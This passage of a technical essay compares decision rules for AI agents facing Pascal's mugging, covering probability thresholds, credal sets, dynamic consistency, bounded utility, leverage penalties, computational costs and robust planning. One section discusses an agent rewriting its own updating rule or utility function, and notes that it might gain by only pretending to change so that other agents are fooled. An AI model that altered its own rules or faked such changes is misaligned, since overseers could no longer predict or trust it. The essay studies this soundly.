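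A threshold that covers the agent's whole lifetime prevents this. Kosonen reports that Monton and Smith hold a view of this kind, on which an agent should judge relevantly similar choices together and should not ignore a probability if the total across those choices is above the threshold. The agent then counts the risk in every task and declines every shortcut. The drawback is that its choice in the last task depends on the 999,999 tasks before it, since it would have taken the same shortcut if that had been its only task. The agent also has to forecast its future choices and decide which of them are similar.

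Small chances can also add up over a lifetime of muggings. If the agent expects to meet 10¹¹ muggers, each with an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his word, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10⁻⁵. That is above the threshold, so the agent takes their promises into account and pays them all. Kosonen points out that the combined chance grows this way only if the individual chances are independent. If all the muggers' claims depend on whether the same magical powers exist, meeting more muggers hardly raises the combined chance, and the agent can keep refusing to pay.

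The same problem arises between agents. In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has a tiny chance of success, and using it leaves its operator slightly worse off. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid almost certainly hits, although together they would very probably have stopped it. The operators could instead consider whether the group's combined chance of success is large enough to count. But then what each operator should do depends on how many others face the same choice, perhaps in a distant galaxy, and an operator usually can't know how many there are.

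The size of the group can also depend on whether the agent ignores small risks. Suppose the agent thinks there is a tiny chance that countless others face such choices. If it ignores that chance, the group is small and it may go on ignoring small risks, but if it counts the chance, the group is large and it may no longer ignore them.

If an agent judges its choices as a series, the threshold may make little difference. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, once we consider the larger series a decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. This is persuasive for the shortcuts, where the series is long enough for disasters to happen, but much less so for the test case, where even a million years of daily offers would almost certainly bring no payoff.

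### News that overturns a cautious plan

An agent with a credal set can abandon its plan after updating every function in the set correctly. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) shows this with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent's set covers everything from 30 to 50 red balls. The agent will win a prize if the ball drawn is yellow, and it can choose either black or red as a second color that wins the same prize. It will learn whether the ball is yellow before it chooses.

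At the start, "red or yellow" covers 80 balls under every function, while "black or yellow" might cover only 70, so a Gamma-maximin agent plans to choose red. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, its lowest credence in black is 40/90, or about 0.44, and its lowest credence in red is 30/70, or about 0.43, so it chooses black instead. The yellow prize had protected the agent against a shortage of red balls, because fewer red balls meant more yellow ones, and the news removed that protection.

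The same thing can happen with a threat. Suppose the agent might meet a mugger who will demand 100 days and threaten 10¹⁸ bad days. The set contains two functions. Function 1 gives a 10⁻² chance of meeting him and a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that he would carry out the threat. Function 2 puts these chances at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁴. The table shows the value of each policy in days.

| | Refusing, judged beforehand | Paying, judged beforehand | Refusing, after meeting him | Paying, after meeting him |
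|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | −0.01 | −1 | −1 | −100 |
| Function 2 | −0.01 | −0.0001 | −10,000 | −100 |
| Worst case | −0.01 | −1 | −10,000 | −100 |

The agent plans to refuse but pays when it meets the mugger. Function 2 was harmless beforehand because it assigned the meeting such a low probability. Once the meeting happens, updating by Bayes's rule removes that low probability from the calculation, and the function's high credence in the threat then determines the worst case.

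According to *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019), no updating rule for agents of this kind can in general preserve both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, the principle that after learning something new, an agent considers only what can still happen. One response is to keep consequentialism and have the agent predict its own changes of mind, so that it picks the best plan it will actually carry out. In the example, such an agent would expect to pay. Hill (2020) argues that theorists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version removes the conflict.

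### Rectangular sets

A designer can keep both principles by restricting which credal sets the agent may have. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, call the permitted sets rectangular. Suppose the first piece of news will tell the agent whether F is true. For any three functions m, p and p′ in the set, the set must also contain

m(F) × p(· | F) + m(not F) × p′(· | not F)

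This new function takes the probability of the news from m. It takes the probabilities of what happens afterwards from p if F is true and from p′ if F is false. The same condition applies at every later stage. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent using Gamma-maximin at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each function in the set by Bayes's rule.

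A set that fails the condition can be enlarged until it meets it. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) calls the result the rectangular hull. In the threat example, the hull includes a function that combines Function 1's 10⁻² chance of meeting the mugger with Function 2's 10⁻¹⁴ chance that he would carry out the threat. Beforehand, refusing is worth −10⁻² × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10¹⁸ = −100 days under this function, while the worst case for paying is still −1 day. With the enlarged set, the agent therefore plans to pay and keeps to that plan.

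Enlarging the set also distorts what the agent knows about the urn. The agent knows that exactly 40 of the 120 balls are black, but the hull contains functions that put the chance of black anywhere from 26% to 43%. Enlarging the set also makes the agent prefer "black or yellow" from the start, which reverses the cautious preference the original set was meant to capture. Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal in a similar urn and accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such cases.

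They think the condition is natural when the agent's uncertainty concerns one step at a time, such as when a quantity moves up or down by one at each step and the range of probabilities for a rise is always the same. They also distinguish the set of probability functions that an agent thinks might be true from the set it uses to choose. The second set may be larger because it reflects the agent's planning. This distinction answers the complaint about the black balls, but it doesn't make an agent that plans to pay muggers any more useful.

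Rectangularity also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. A credal set can be rectangular for an agent that first learns whether a ball is green but not for one that first learns whether it is red. The designer therefore has to specify in advance what the agent will learn and when, but unusual offers from strangers can rarely be anticipated in this way. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) extends the idea to models of caution that don't use credal sets.

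### Updating that protects the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the set unchanged and change how the agent updates it. After getting the news, the agent applies Bayes's rule to only some of its functions, chosen so that its original plan still looks best. In the urn example, it can keep the functions under which the urn holds at least as many red balls as black. Its lowest credence in red is then one half, so it chooses red as planned. In the threat example, it can drop Function 2, under which paying is better, and refuse to pay.

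The drawback is that the agent's beliefs after the news depend on what it had planned and what other options it had. Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option that pays 19/36 of the prize if the ball is either black or red. When the agent wins nothing on yellow, it plans to choose black, so after ruling out yellow it must keep only the probability functions that give black a probability of at least 19/36. When it wins on yellow, it plans to choose red, so it must keep only those that give black a probability of at most 17/36. The urn and the news are the same in both cases, but the two sets share no functions.

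The protection also covers only the chosen plan. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no updating rule of this general kind always preserves the agent's full ranking of the available plans. If the agent can't carry out its first choice, it may no longer prefer the plan it had ranked second.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice for agents with credal sets. It lets an agent keep to its plan without dropping the probability functions that conflict with it. After the news, the agent keeps the weight that each function gave to the news, instead of rescaling the function so that its probabilities add up to 1. It then adds the expected utility of its plan in the branches that didn't happen.

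In the urn example, a function with 30 red balls carries along 50/120 of a prize for the yellow balls, and a function with 50 red balls carries along 30/120. Choosing red is then worth 80/120 under both, while choosing black might be worth only 70/120, exactly as before the news. In the threat example, the agent still multiplies Function 2's warning by the 10⁻⁶ chance of meeting the mugger. Refusing is worth −0.01 under both functions, so the agent refuses. (The theory normally requires bounded utility, but rescaling the days to fit doesn't change the comparison.)

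This agent has to remember its plans for situations that it knows didn't arise and put a value on them, so it gives up consequentialism. Making the agent keep to a plan also doesn't improve the plan. If the agent is certain to meet the mugger and its credence in the threat ranges from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶, it plans from the start to pay 1 day, and both methods make sure that it pays.

An agent with a wide credal set can also do worse over a long series of ordinary choices. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, simulated players who bet on a coin of unknown bias over 1,000 games, seeing four new tosses before each bet. One player had a single probability function and maximised expected winnings. The others had sets of functions and used nine different decision rules. None of them did better than the single-function player at any bias, and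 they all did worse when the bias was strong. They were also more prone to net losses, because they declined bets whose winnings would have covered later losses. The single-function player did well because even a few tosses were informative, and meetings with muggers are unlikely to provide such useful evidence.

### Bounds and penalties that start afresh

Agents that maximise expected utility need no special set or updating rule to keep to their plans. As Hanany and Klibanoff put it, dynamic consistency comes "for free" with Bayes's rule. Because a plan's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each possible piece of news, the agent will not later want to change any part of the plan that was best at the start.

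This depends on the agent using the same utility function before and after the news. For a bounded agent, the function has to apply to its whole history, including past happy days. Suppose the ceiling is at a million days, and the agent expects to gain a million days and then be offered a coin flip that would win another million or lose 600,000. Keeping the million has a utility of 500,000, while flipping has an expected utility of about 476,000, so the agent plans to decline. But if the designer has it count gains and losses from zero at every step, the flip seems worth ½ × 500,000 − ½ × 375,000 = 62,500 when it is offered, and the agent accepts.

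Resetting the bound also removes the limit on what a mugger can get by repeating his promises. At a credence of 1 in 100,000, the agent will give up about 10 days for every promise instead of about 10 in total. Limiting the utility of each day does not bound the total, because 10¹⁸ happy days worth at most 1 each can still add up to 10¹⁸.

An agent has to apply a leverage penalty once, in its prior, and not recalculate it later. In the earlier example with k at 0.5, a miracle raises the agent's credence in a promise of 10¹⁸ days from 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the agent plans to pay if it sees one. If it recalculates the penalty before choosing, its credence drops back to 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ and it refuses. If it instead revises its prior after a miracle, as Yudkowsky suggests, it departs from its plan in the opposite direction and pays far more than it had planned to.

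### Planning to refuse

Keeping to a plan protects an agent from muggers only if the plan is to refuse. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal works out his plan before he meets the next mugger. He expects to update by Bayes's rule, and he knows that the mugger will then promise enough days to make the offer worth more than the wallet. Whatever the mugger looks like, accepting has the higher expected utility by Pascal's present standards too. A plain expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility therefore plans to hand over its wallet every time, and it keeps to that plan.

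Arnauld hopes that Pascal will plan to refuse if he allows for his own errors. In the simple model from earlier, the mugger's true chance of being honest is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal can't tell which, so his average credence is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses the higher chance, he should refuse an offer that seems worth 1.5 days. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to make the offer seem equally good, and at the average credence that promise is worth more than 7,500 days. Pascal should turn down the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less so, because a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

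Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his average credence, which would lead him to accept both offers. Arnauld replies that Pascal's real judgements are worth something, so he ought to adjust his credence to some extent and can make mistakes about how much.

Russell then tries a more realistic model that uses log odds, the logarithm of the odds on a claim. In base 10, a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of about −16. Pascal's prior for the true log odds is a normal distribution with a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2, and the errors in his estimates have a standard deviation of 3. Arnauld calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, so he should refuse an offer that seems worth 100 times its price but accept one that seems worth 1,000 times its price. He should multiply an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by about 1,500, so he should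 accept some offers that seem worth less than a hundredth of their price.

The figure of 225 seems too favourable to Arnauld. Given an estimate of 10⁻¹², this model implies that the true log odds have a mean of about −14.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. Averaging the probabilities over that range gives about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², because a few high values dominate the average. Pascal should then raise his estimate slightly and accept the hundredfold offer. Arnauld admits that the correction is finite, so a large enough promise overcomes it on either calculation.

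### Whether an agent would rewrite its own rule

An agent that can edit its own program may not keep the rule its designer chose. In the threat example, the Gamma-maximin agent prefers to refuse, which has a worst case of −0.01 days, but it can foresee that ordinary updating will lead it to pay, which has a worst case of −1 day. It would give up anything less than 0.99 days to replace its updating rule with one that makes it follow its plan. A bounded agent whose count restarts at every step has a similar reason to stop restarting it. Such changes aren't always improvements, since a discounting agent would bind itself to the ruinous million-dollar coin flip described earlier.

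A plain maximiser normally has a strong reason to leave its utility function alone. If it wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead, it judges the change by how many paperclips would result. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that there are exceptions, but that an agent would usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the change.

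Miller and colleagues use Pascal's mugging as one example. A stranger tells a paperclip maximiser that he controls the universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over some resources. A credence of about 10⁻¹² in the threat may be enough to make the maximiser comply. They suggest that the agent might therefore change its utility function so that giving in is no longer worthwhile, and let potential muggers see the change.

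This reasoning doesn't apply to promises. The maximiser in the test case expects a net gain of 99 days each time it gives up one, so becoming immune would be a loss by its old utility function. Threats are different, because the agent would rather not receive them. Giving in loses it 1 day, while refusing loses it 100 days in expectation, all from the tiny chance that the mugger is able and willing to carry out his threat. Immunity therefore benefits the agent only if it deters more than 99% of the muggers who would have carried out their threats. Deterring liars only saves the agent the days it would have given them, which the comparison already counts. A being that can inflict 10¹⁸ bad days may have little need for the agent's one day, and it may not check the agent's code before making threats.

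The agent would also have to define the blackmail it refuses to give in to. Miller and colleagues note that this is hard, since a barista also withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95. They add that the agent would do better still by only pretending to change, so other agents would demand evidence that is hard to fake. An agent that did change would judge any further change by its new utility function, so it might have no reason to correct a flawed definition.

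## What each agent has to compute

The test case gives the agent two outcomes and an exact credence in each. In the real world, an agent has to think of the possible outcomes itself and estimate their probabilities. It can't consider everything that might happen, so it has to stop searching at some point. The four remedies differ in how soon the agent can stop and how precisely it has to estimate the probabilities.

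### Leaving hypotheses out

Suppose the agent drops some hypotheses whose probabilities add up to e, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Let K be an option's expected utility if one of the kept hypotheses is true, and D its expected utility if one of the dropped ones is. The full expected utility is (1 − e)K + eD, but after pruning the agent uses K alone. The error is

K − [(1 − e)K + eD] = e(K − D)

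K and D both lie between the agent's lowest and highest possible utilities, so pruning shifts the expected utility by at most e times the difference between those bounds.

For the bounded agent with B at 10⁶, the range is 2 million days. If it drops hypotheses with a total probability of 10⁻⁹, no option's value changes by more than 0.002 days, or about three minutes. The agent can stop looking for more hypotheses once one option's lead over every rival, calculated from the hypotheses it has kept, is more than e/(1 − e) times the range, where e is the total probability of those left out. That option is then sure to stay ahead. In the test case, refusing leads by 1 day when the agent leaves out the mugger's claim, so it can refuse without examining that claim as long as everything it has left out has a total probability below about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

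A plain maximiser has no such limit. When it drops a hypothesis with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the value of paying changes from +99 days to −1, and a larger promise makes the change larger. A finite list of hypotheses avoids the divergence that de Blanc proved, but the agent's choice then depends on which hypotheses are on the list, and a mugger can add one by mentioning it.

Even a bounded agent has to keep checking e as evidence comes in. Suppose it dropped hypotheses with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and then saw something that had a one-in-a-billion chance under the hypotheses it kept. If the observation was certain under the dropped hypotheses, their total probability would now be about 9%, and the agent would have to reconsider them.

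### Measuring a probability near the threshold

A discounting agent can ignore hypotheses whose probability is below its threshold, even if utility is unbounded. But it first has to determine which hypotheses those are, and small probabilities take a lot of work to measure.

Suppose the agent estimates a probability t by running a simulation n times and counting how often the event happens. On average it happens n × t times. When t is small, the count typically varies by about √(n × t), so the typical error is about 1/√(n × t) of the true value. A typical error of 10% therefore requires about 100/t trials.

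| Threshold | Trials for a 10% error | Time at a million trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | about 28 hours |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 6,300 years |

If the probability is within 1% of the threshold, the agent needs an error of 1% or less, which takes a hundred times as many trials as an error of 10%. It needs fewer trials to show that a probability is well below the threshold. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ has only a 5% chance of never happening in 3 billion trials, so if it never happens in that many, the agent has fairly good evidence that the probability is lower. The bounded agent with B at 10⁶ also needs fewer trials. When it stands to lose 1 day, its break-even probability is never below about 10⁻⁶, and it can measure a probability of that size to within 10% with 10⁸ trials.

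An agent that knows how an event comes about can avoid most of this work. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance once the ones before it have failed. The agent can simulate each stage 300,000 times and multiply the three estimates. This estimates the overall probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10% in 900,000 trials instead of 100 billion. However, the agent has to model the stages correctly. If it treats the failures as independent when one power cut could cause all three, its answer may be far too low.

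None of this helps with the mugger, because nobody can simulate the Seventh Dimension or has a record of such promises being kept. The agent has to get its credence from a prior or a learned model. A learned model can easily output 10⁻¹⁶, but showing that events given this probability happen about once in 10¹⁶ cases would take around 10¹⁸ comparable cases. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, note that a model's single best estimates are least reliable when probabilities are small.

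In one of their experiments, they keep every probability that makes the data at least 15% as likely as the best estimate does. If an event has not happened in k trials, the highest probability they keep is 1 − 0.15^(1/k). This is 0.85 after one trial, 0.21 after eight, 0.09 after 20 and 0.0019 after 1,000. For large k it is about 1.9/k, so even a billion trials without the event would not rule out a probability of 10⁻⁹. If a model gives a much lower figure, that figure depends on the model's assumptions.

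Hardware can also impose a probability threshold by accident. A program that stores probabilities as 16-bit half-precision numbers can't represent a positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so it rounds the mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ to zero unless it stores logarithms. Planning by sampling has a similar effect. If an agent simulates 10,000 possible futures, it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of including one in which the mugger delivers, so it almost always refuses, even with unbounded utility. But it also misses a one-in-a-million accident 99% of the time. Sampling doesn't protect an agent that reads the mugger's offer and multiplies the probability by the payoff directly.

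### Counting what the agent can affect

An agent with a leverage penalty has to work out how much it could affect under each hypothesis. If a hypothesis is a program that simulates a world, the agent could run it once for each action and compare the results. But simulating N people takes at least N steps, and no general method can tell in advance whether a program will finish.

The mugger states N himself, so the agent doesn't have to count. The agent may not need the number anyway, since the promise is worth at most k days whatever N is. Counting is harder when nobody has stated the stakes, as with the physicist's equations for dark energy. To apply the penalty consistently, an agent would have to search every theory for consequences like the one her colleague found.

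If the agent also penalises complexity, it can safely prune hypotheses even with unbounded utility. A hypothesis that takes L bits to describe adds at most k × 2^(−L) days to the sum. If the agent leaves out hypotheses whose 2^(−L) terms add up to e, the sum changes by at most k × e days before the remaining probabilities are rescaled. With k at 100 and e at one in a million, that is 0.0001 days. Evidence that favours the dropped hypotheses by a billion to one, such as a miracle, can raise this limit by a factor of up to a billion.

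The hard part is finding L, the length of the shortest program that fits a hypothesis, because no algorithm can do this for every hypothesis. The agent can look for short descriptions with a data compressor, but a longer search may always find a shorter one. Its estimate of the prior can therefore only rise as it searches, so if it stops early, it will give the mugger's story too little credence. This mistake is fairly harmless in the test case.

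Hutter described an approximation of AIXI that considers only programs up to L bits long and stops each one after a fixed number of steps. It still has to try about 2^L programs, so covering a 60-bit story takes around 10¹⁸ runs for each decision. A later approximation, MC-AIXI, is practical enough to learn simple games. It replaces the programs with a mixture of small models that predict the next observation from the last few, and it plans by sampling possible futures. But these models predict only observations and rewards and contain no people or causal nodes for the agent to count, so a designer who wanted a leverage penalty would have to add a richer model of the world.

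### Finding the worst case

An agent with a credal set can find an option's lowest expected utility without checking every probability function in the set. Expected utility is a sum of utilities weighted by their probabilities, so if the set has flat sides and finitely many corners, or vertices, the lowest value is always at a vertex. A range of credences from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶ has two ends, so a Gamma-maximin agent does two calculations for each option.

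Maximality also requires checking only the vertices, because the difference between two options' expected utilities is a weighted sum too. Checking the vertices isn't enough for E-admissibility. The earlier example had one bet that pays 10 if an unknown coin lands heads, another that pays 10 if it lands tails, and a third option that pays 4 for certain. If the third option paid 6 instead, it would be best when the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, but not at either end of the range. An agent that checked only the ends would wrongly forbid it. The agent can apply the rule correctly by solving a linear program for each option, which searches the whole set for a probability function that makes the option best.

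The number of vertices can grow very quickly. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a programming language in which some coin flips have known odds and others have unknown odds. In one example, a robot must move forward twice, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program checks the four combinations of extremes and computes that the robot's chance of reaching its goal is between 36% and 81%. With k unknown coins there are 2ᵏ combinations, so 60 coins would require about 10¹⁸ checks. No fast method is likely to give exact bounds in every case, because the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

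The language has two faster methods. The first adjusts the unknown odds step by step to make the result worse, but it can get stuck before reaching the worst result. On versions of Ellsberg's urn with increasing numbers of colours, it stayed accurate up to nine. The second carries a range of values through the program in a single pass. The final range always contains the right answer, but it can be much too wide.

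For example, suppose a fair coin is flipped, and then a coin with unknown odds decides whether the agent gets nothing or a payoff, which is +10 if the fair coin landed heads and −10 if it landed tails. The expected gains and losses cancel whatever the unknown odds are, so the gamble is worth exactly 0. The single-pass method lets the unknown odds differ between heads and tails, so it gives a range from −5 to 5. A Gamma-maximin agent that relied on this range would give up almost 5 to avoid a gamble worth 0 under every probability function in its set.

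### Planning several steps ahead

Most planners model a series of choices as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions available in each, the reward for each action, and the probability that the action leads to each next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in some set. It applies Gamma-maximin to whole policies by looking for the one with the best worst case.

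Planning is easiest if the worst case for one state and action doesn't depend on the worst case for any other. The agent can then solve a small problem for each:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ × min Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, r(s, a) is the reward for action a, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The minimum is over every p permitted for that state and action. The agent starts with a guess at each state's value and applies the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

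Researchers call such a set (s, a)-rectangular, a condition closely related to the one that lets a Gamma-maximin agent keep to its plans. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other. The best policy may then choose between actions at random. Suppose a mugger threatens 10¹⁸ bad days, and the set contains two functions. Under one, the harm has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of following a refusal and no chance of following payment. The other swaps these two probabilities. The worst case is −100 days for refusing and −101 for paying 1 day, but −50.5 for tossing a fair coin to decide. If the two probabilities could vary separately, the coin toss would have a worst case of −100.5, and the agent would refuse.

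Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, report that their methods for several common s-rectangular sets are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, proves good upper bounds on running time for sets that cap either the total or the largest deviation from a best estimate, but finds that planning is hard for sets of some other shapes.

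Without rectangularity, planning can be much harder. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that for general sets, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for doing so would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the example behind the proof. The agent has only one action, so it has nothing to decide. The transition probabilities depend on n unknown numbers between 0 and 1, which must jointly satisfy several constraints. A very large reward pushes the worst-case numbers towards 0 or 1, so finding them amounts to choosing 0 or 1 for each number so that every constraint holds. The agent can't solve this one state at a time, because each choice affects which values are allowed in other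 states. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, without further assumptions, only rectangular sets allow state-by-state planning.

Enlarging a general set until it is rectangular can again make the agent give in to threats. Suppose the agent will meet two muggers who each claim to be the only Operator of the Seventh Dimension. Each demands 60 days and threatens 10¹⁸ bad days. Under every function in the agent's set, the two muggers' chances of being honest add up to at most 10⁻¹⁶. The worst case is −100 days for refusing both, −160 for paying one and −120 for paying both, so the agent refuses both. A rectangular set would let each mugger have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest. The worst case for refusing both would then be −200 days, so the agent would pay both.

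Whether planning is efficient also depends on the discount factor, γ. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, prove that a standard method takes polynomial time for (s, a)-rectangular sets with flat sides if γ is fixed. If γ can vary, a polynomial-time method for deciding whether any policy guarantees a given value would settle a long-standing open question about parity games, a type of two-player game. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the running time of most algorithms grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

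This matters for muggings because a discount factor also limits utility. If each happy day has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.999999, an endless series of happy days is worth only 1/(1 − γ) = 1 million. For 10¹⁸ consecutive happy days to count at close to full value, 1/(1 − γ) would have to be well above 10¹⁸, and the running time would grow to match. So the methods that make robust planning practical work best for agents that a mugger can't tempt with very long-lasting rewards.

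### Credal agents that researchers have built

Researchers have recently built learning agents that use sets of probabilities, but none of those described here was tested on a mugging. Like Liell-Cock and Staton's robot, these agents faced ordinary worst cases with fairly large probabilities.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It stores only the vertices of its set. New evidence moves the vertices but never adds any, so learning doesn't fill the agent's memory with new functions.

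In their main learning test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying machine also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to whether the world was risky, and planned for the worst case. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that had a definite prior. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the machine with the highest estimated value. Regret is how much less an agent could expect to earn than one that knew which world it was in.

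| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The set protected the agent well compared with a badly wrong prior, but it gave no benefit over an accurate one. In the mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent's median regret was 39.6 out of a possible 40, so it nearly always used the worse machine. The regret figures imply that the trap went off on about 1% of pulls, which is 100 trillion times the mugger's probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The agent handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it hasn't yet had to plan several steps ahead.

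Löhr and colleagues' main system adds a credal set to an ordinary image classifier. It compares each new image with the training images and gives a wider range of probabilities when it finds few similar ones. The system needs only one trained network and took about a tenth as long to prepare as methods that train several. Its decision rule is a form of Gamma-maximin that counts only losses above a chosen level.

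They also ran a driving simulation in which a short route crossed three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, and a long detour was safe. The short route had a higher expected reward (20.4 versus 14) but ended in a crash about 27% of the time. An agent that maximised expected reward using its best estimates usually took the short route. An agent that judged routes by their worst tenth of outcomes, but used single estimates, took it whenever it had seen no crashes there, because it then estimated the risk as zero. The agent with a credal set never crashed, however few times it had observed the hazards.

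That agent could trust the detour because it had seen each of the other squares 1,000 times without a crash. But the upper limit of 0.0019 on each square's crash probability still gave a worst-case crash risk of 4.6% over the detour's 25 squares. With fewer observations, the detour would have looked dangerous too.

The same method would work very badly against threats. Suppose an agent has refused 1,000 threats without harm and sets its upper probability from that record alone. That probability is again 0.0019, so refusing a threat of 10¹⁸ bad days has a worst-case expected value of about −1.9 × 10¹⁵ days, and the agent will give up almost anything to avoid it. It would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ harmless refusals before it would refuse to give up even 1 day. If its utility had a floor at minus a million days, about 2 million would be enough.

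## How predictable each agent is near its cut-off

An overseer who knows an agent's rule and settings should be able to predict how it will respond to an unlikely offer. This is easy when the offer is far from the agent's cut-off, but close to it the response can depend on a tiny difference in probability or on facts unrelated to the offer. To stay useful, the agent should also still take worthwhile long shots and guard against real but improbable disasters.

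### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why every cut-off seems wrong at some point. They imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so its holder almost certainly dies that night.

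Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. An agent that refuses some trade is timid, in Beckstead and Thomas's terms, meaning that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slight drop in its probability. An agent that accepts every trade and prefers the last ticket to the first is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. The only other possibility is an agent with intransitive preferences, which prefers each ticket to the one before but doesn't prefer the last to the first.

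The argument works for any figures that meet one condition, which is that for any prize and any probability, some larger prize makes up for a small enough drop in probability. A finite series of such drops leads from certainty to any probability above zero, so an agent with transitive preferences must end up reckless. The devil could also run the series with years of suffering instead of prizes. A timid agent would then sometimes turn down a huge reduction in suffering to avoid a slightly higher chance of any suffering.

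*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post prompted by the paradox, suggests that people can set formal decision theory aside when the values get huge. A person can do this without deciding where "huge" begins, but a designer would have to write that point into the program, which would add another cut-off.

### Where each agent stops

A plain maximiser accepts every trade, because each one multiplies its expected years of life by 9.99. This makes it easy to predict until someone mentions an infinite prize. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some weak assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of living forever to any finite life, so it would stop pursuing eternal life only if that were proved impossible.

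The bounded agent with u(x) = Bx/(B + |x|) accepts a trade if 0.999 × u(10x) > u(x), where x is the number of days on its present ticket. This holds when x is below 899 × B. With B at 10⁶ days, the agent accepts seven trades and refuses the eighth. By then it has a 99.3% chance of 10 million years, which seems a sensible place to stop.

The same agent looks less sensible in another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples. A raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000, but it fails 1% of the time, and then it saves only 999. Each further improvement multiplies the lives saved when the machine works by ten and reduces the lives saved when it fails by one. If the agent's utility depends on lives saved and B is a million, it accepts the first 11 improvements and refuses the 12th. It would rather save one more life in the 1% of cases where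 the machine fails than save 10¹⁵ people instead of 10¹⁴ in the other 99%.

An agent that ignores probabilities below 10⁻⁹ accepts the devil's first 20,712 trades and refuses the next. It isn't reckless in the strict sense, but it has given up a sure year of life for about one chance in a billion of living past the night. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that no threshold rules out every objectionable long shot without also ruling out acceptable ones.

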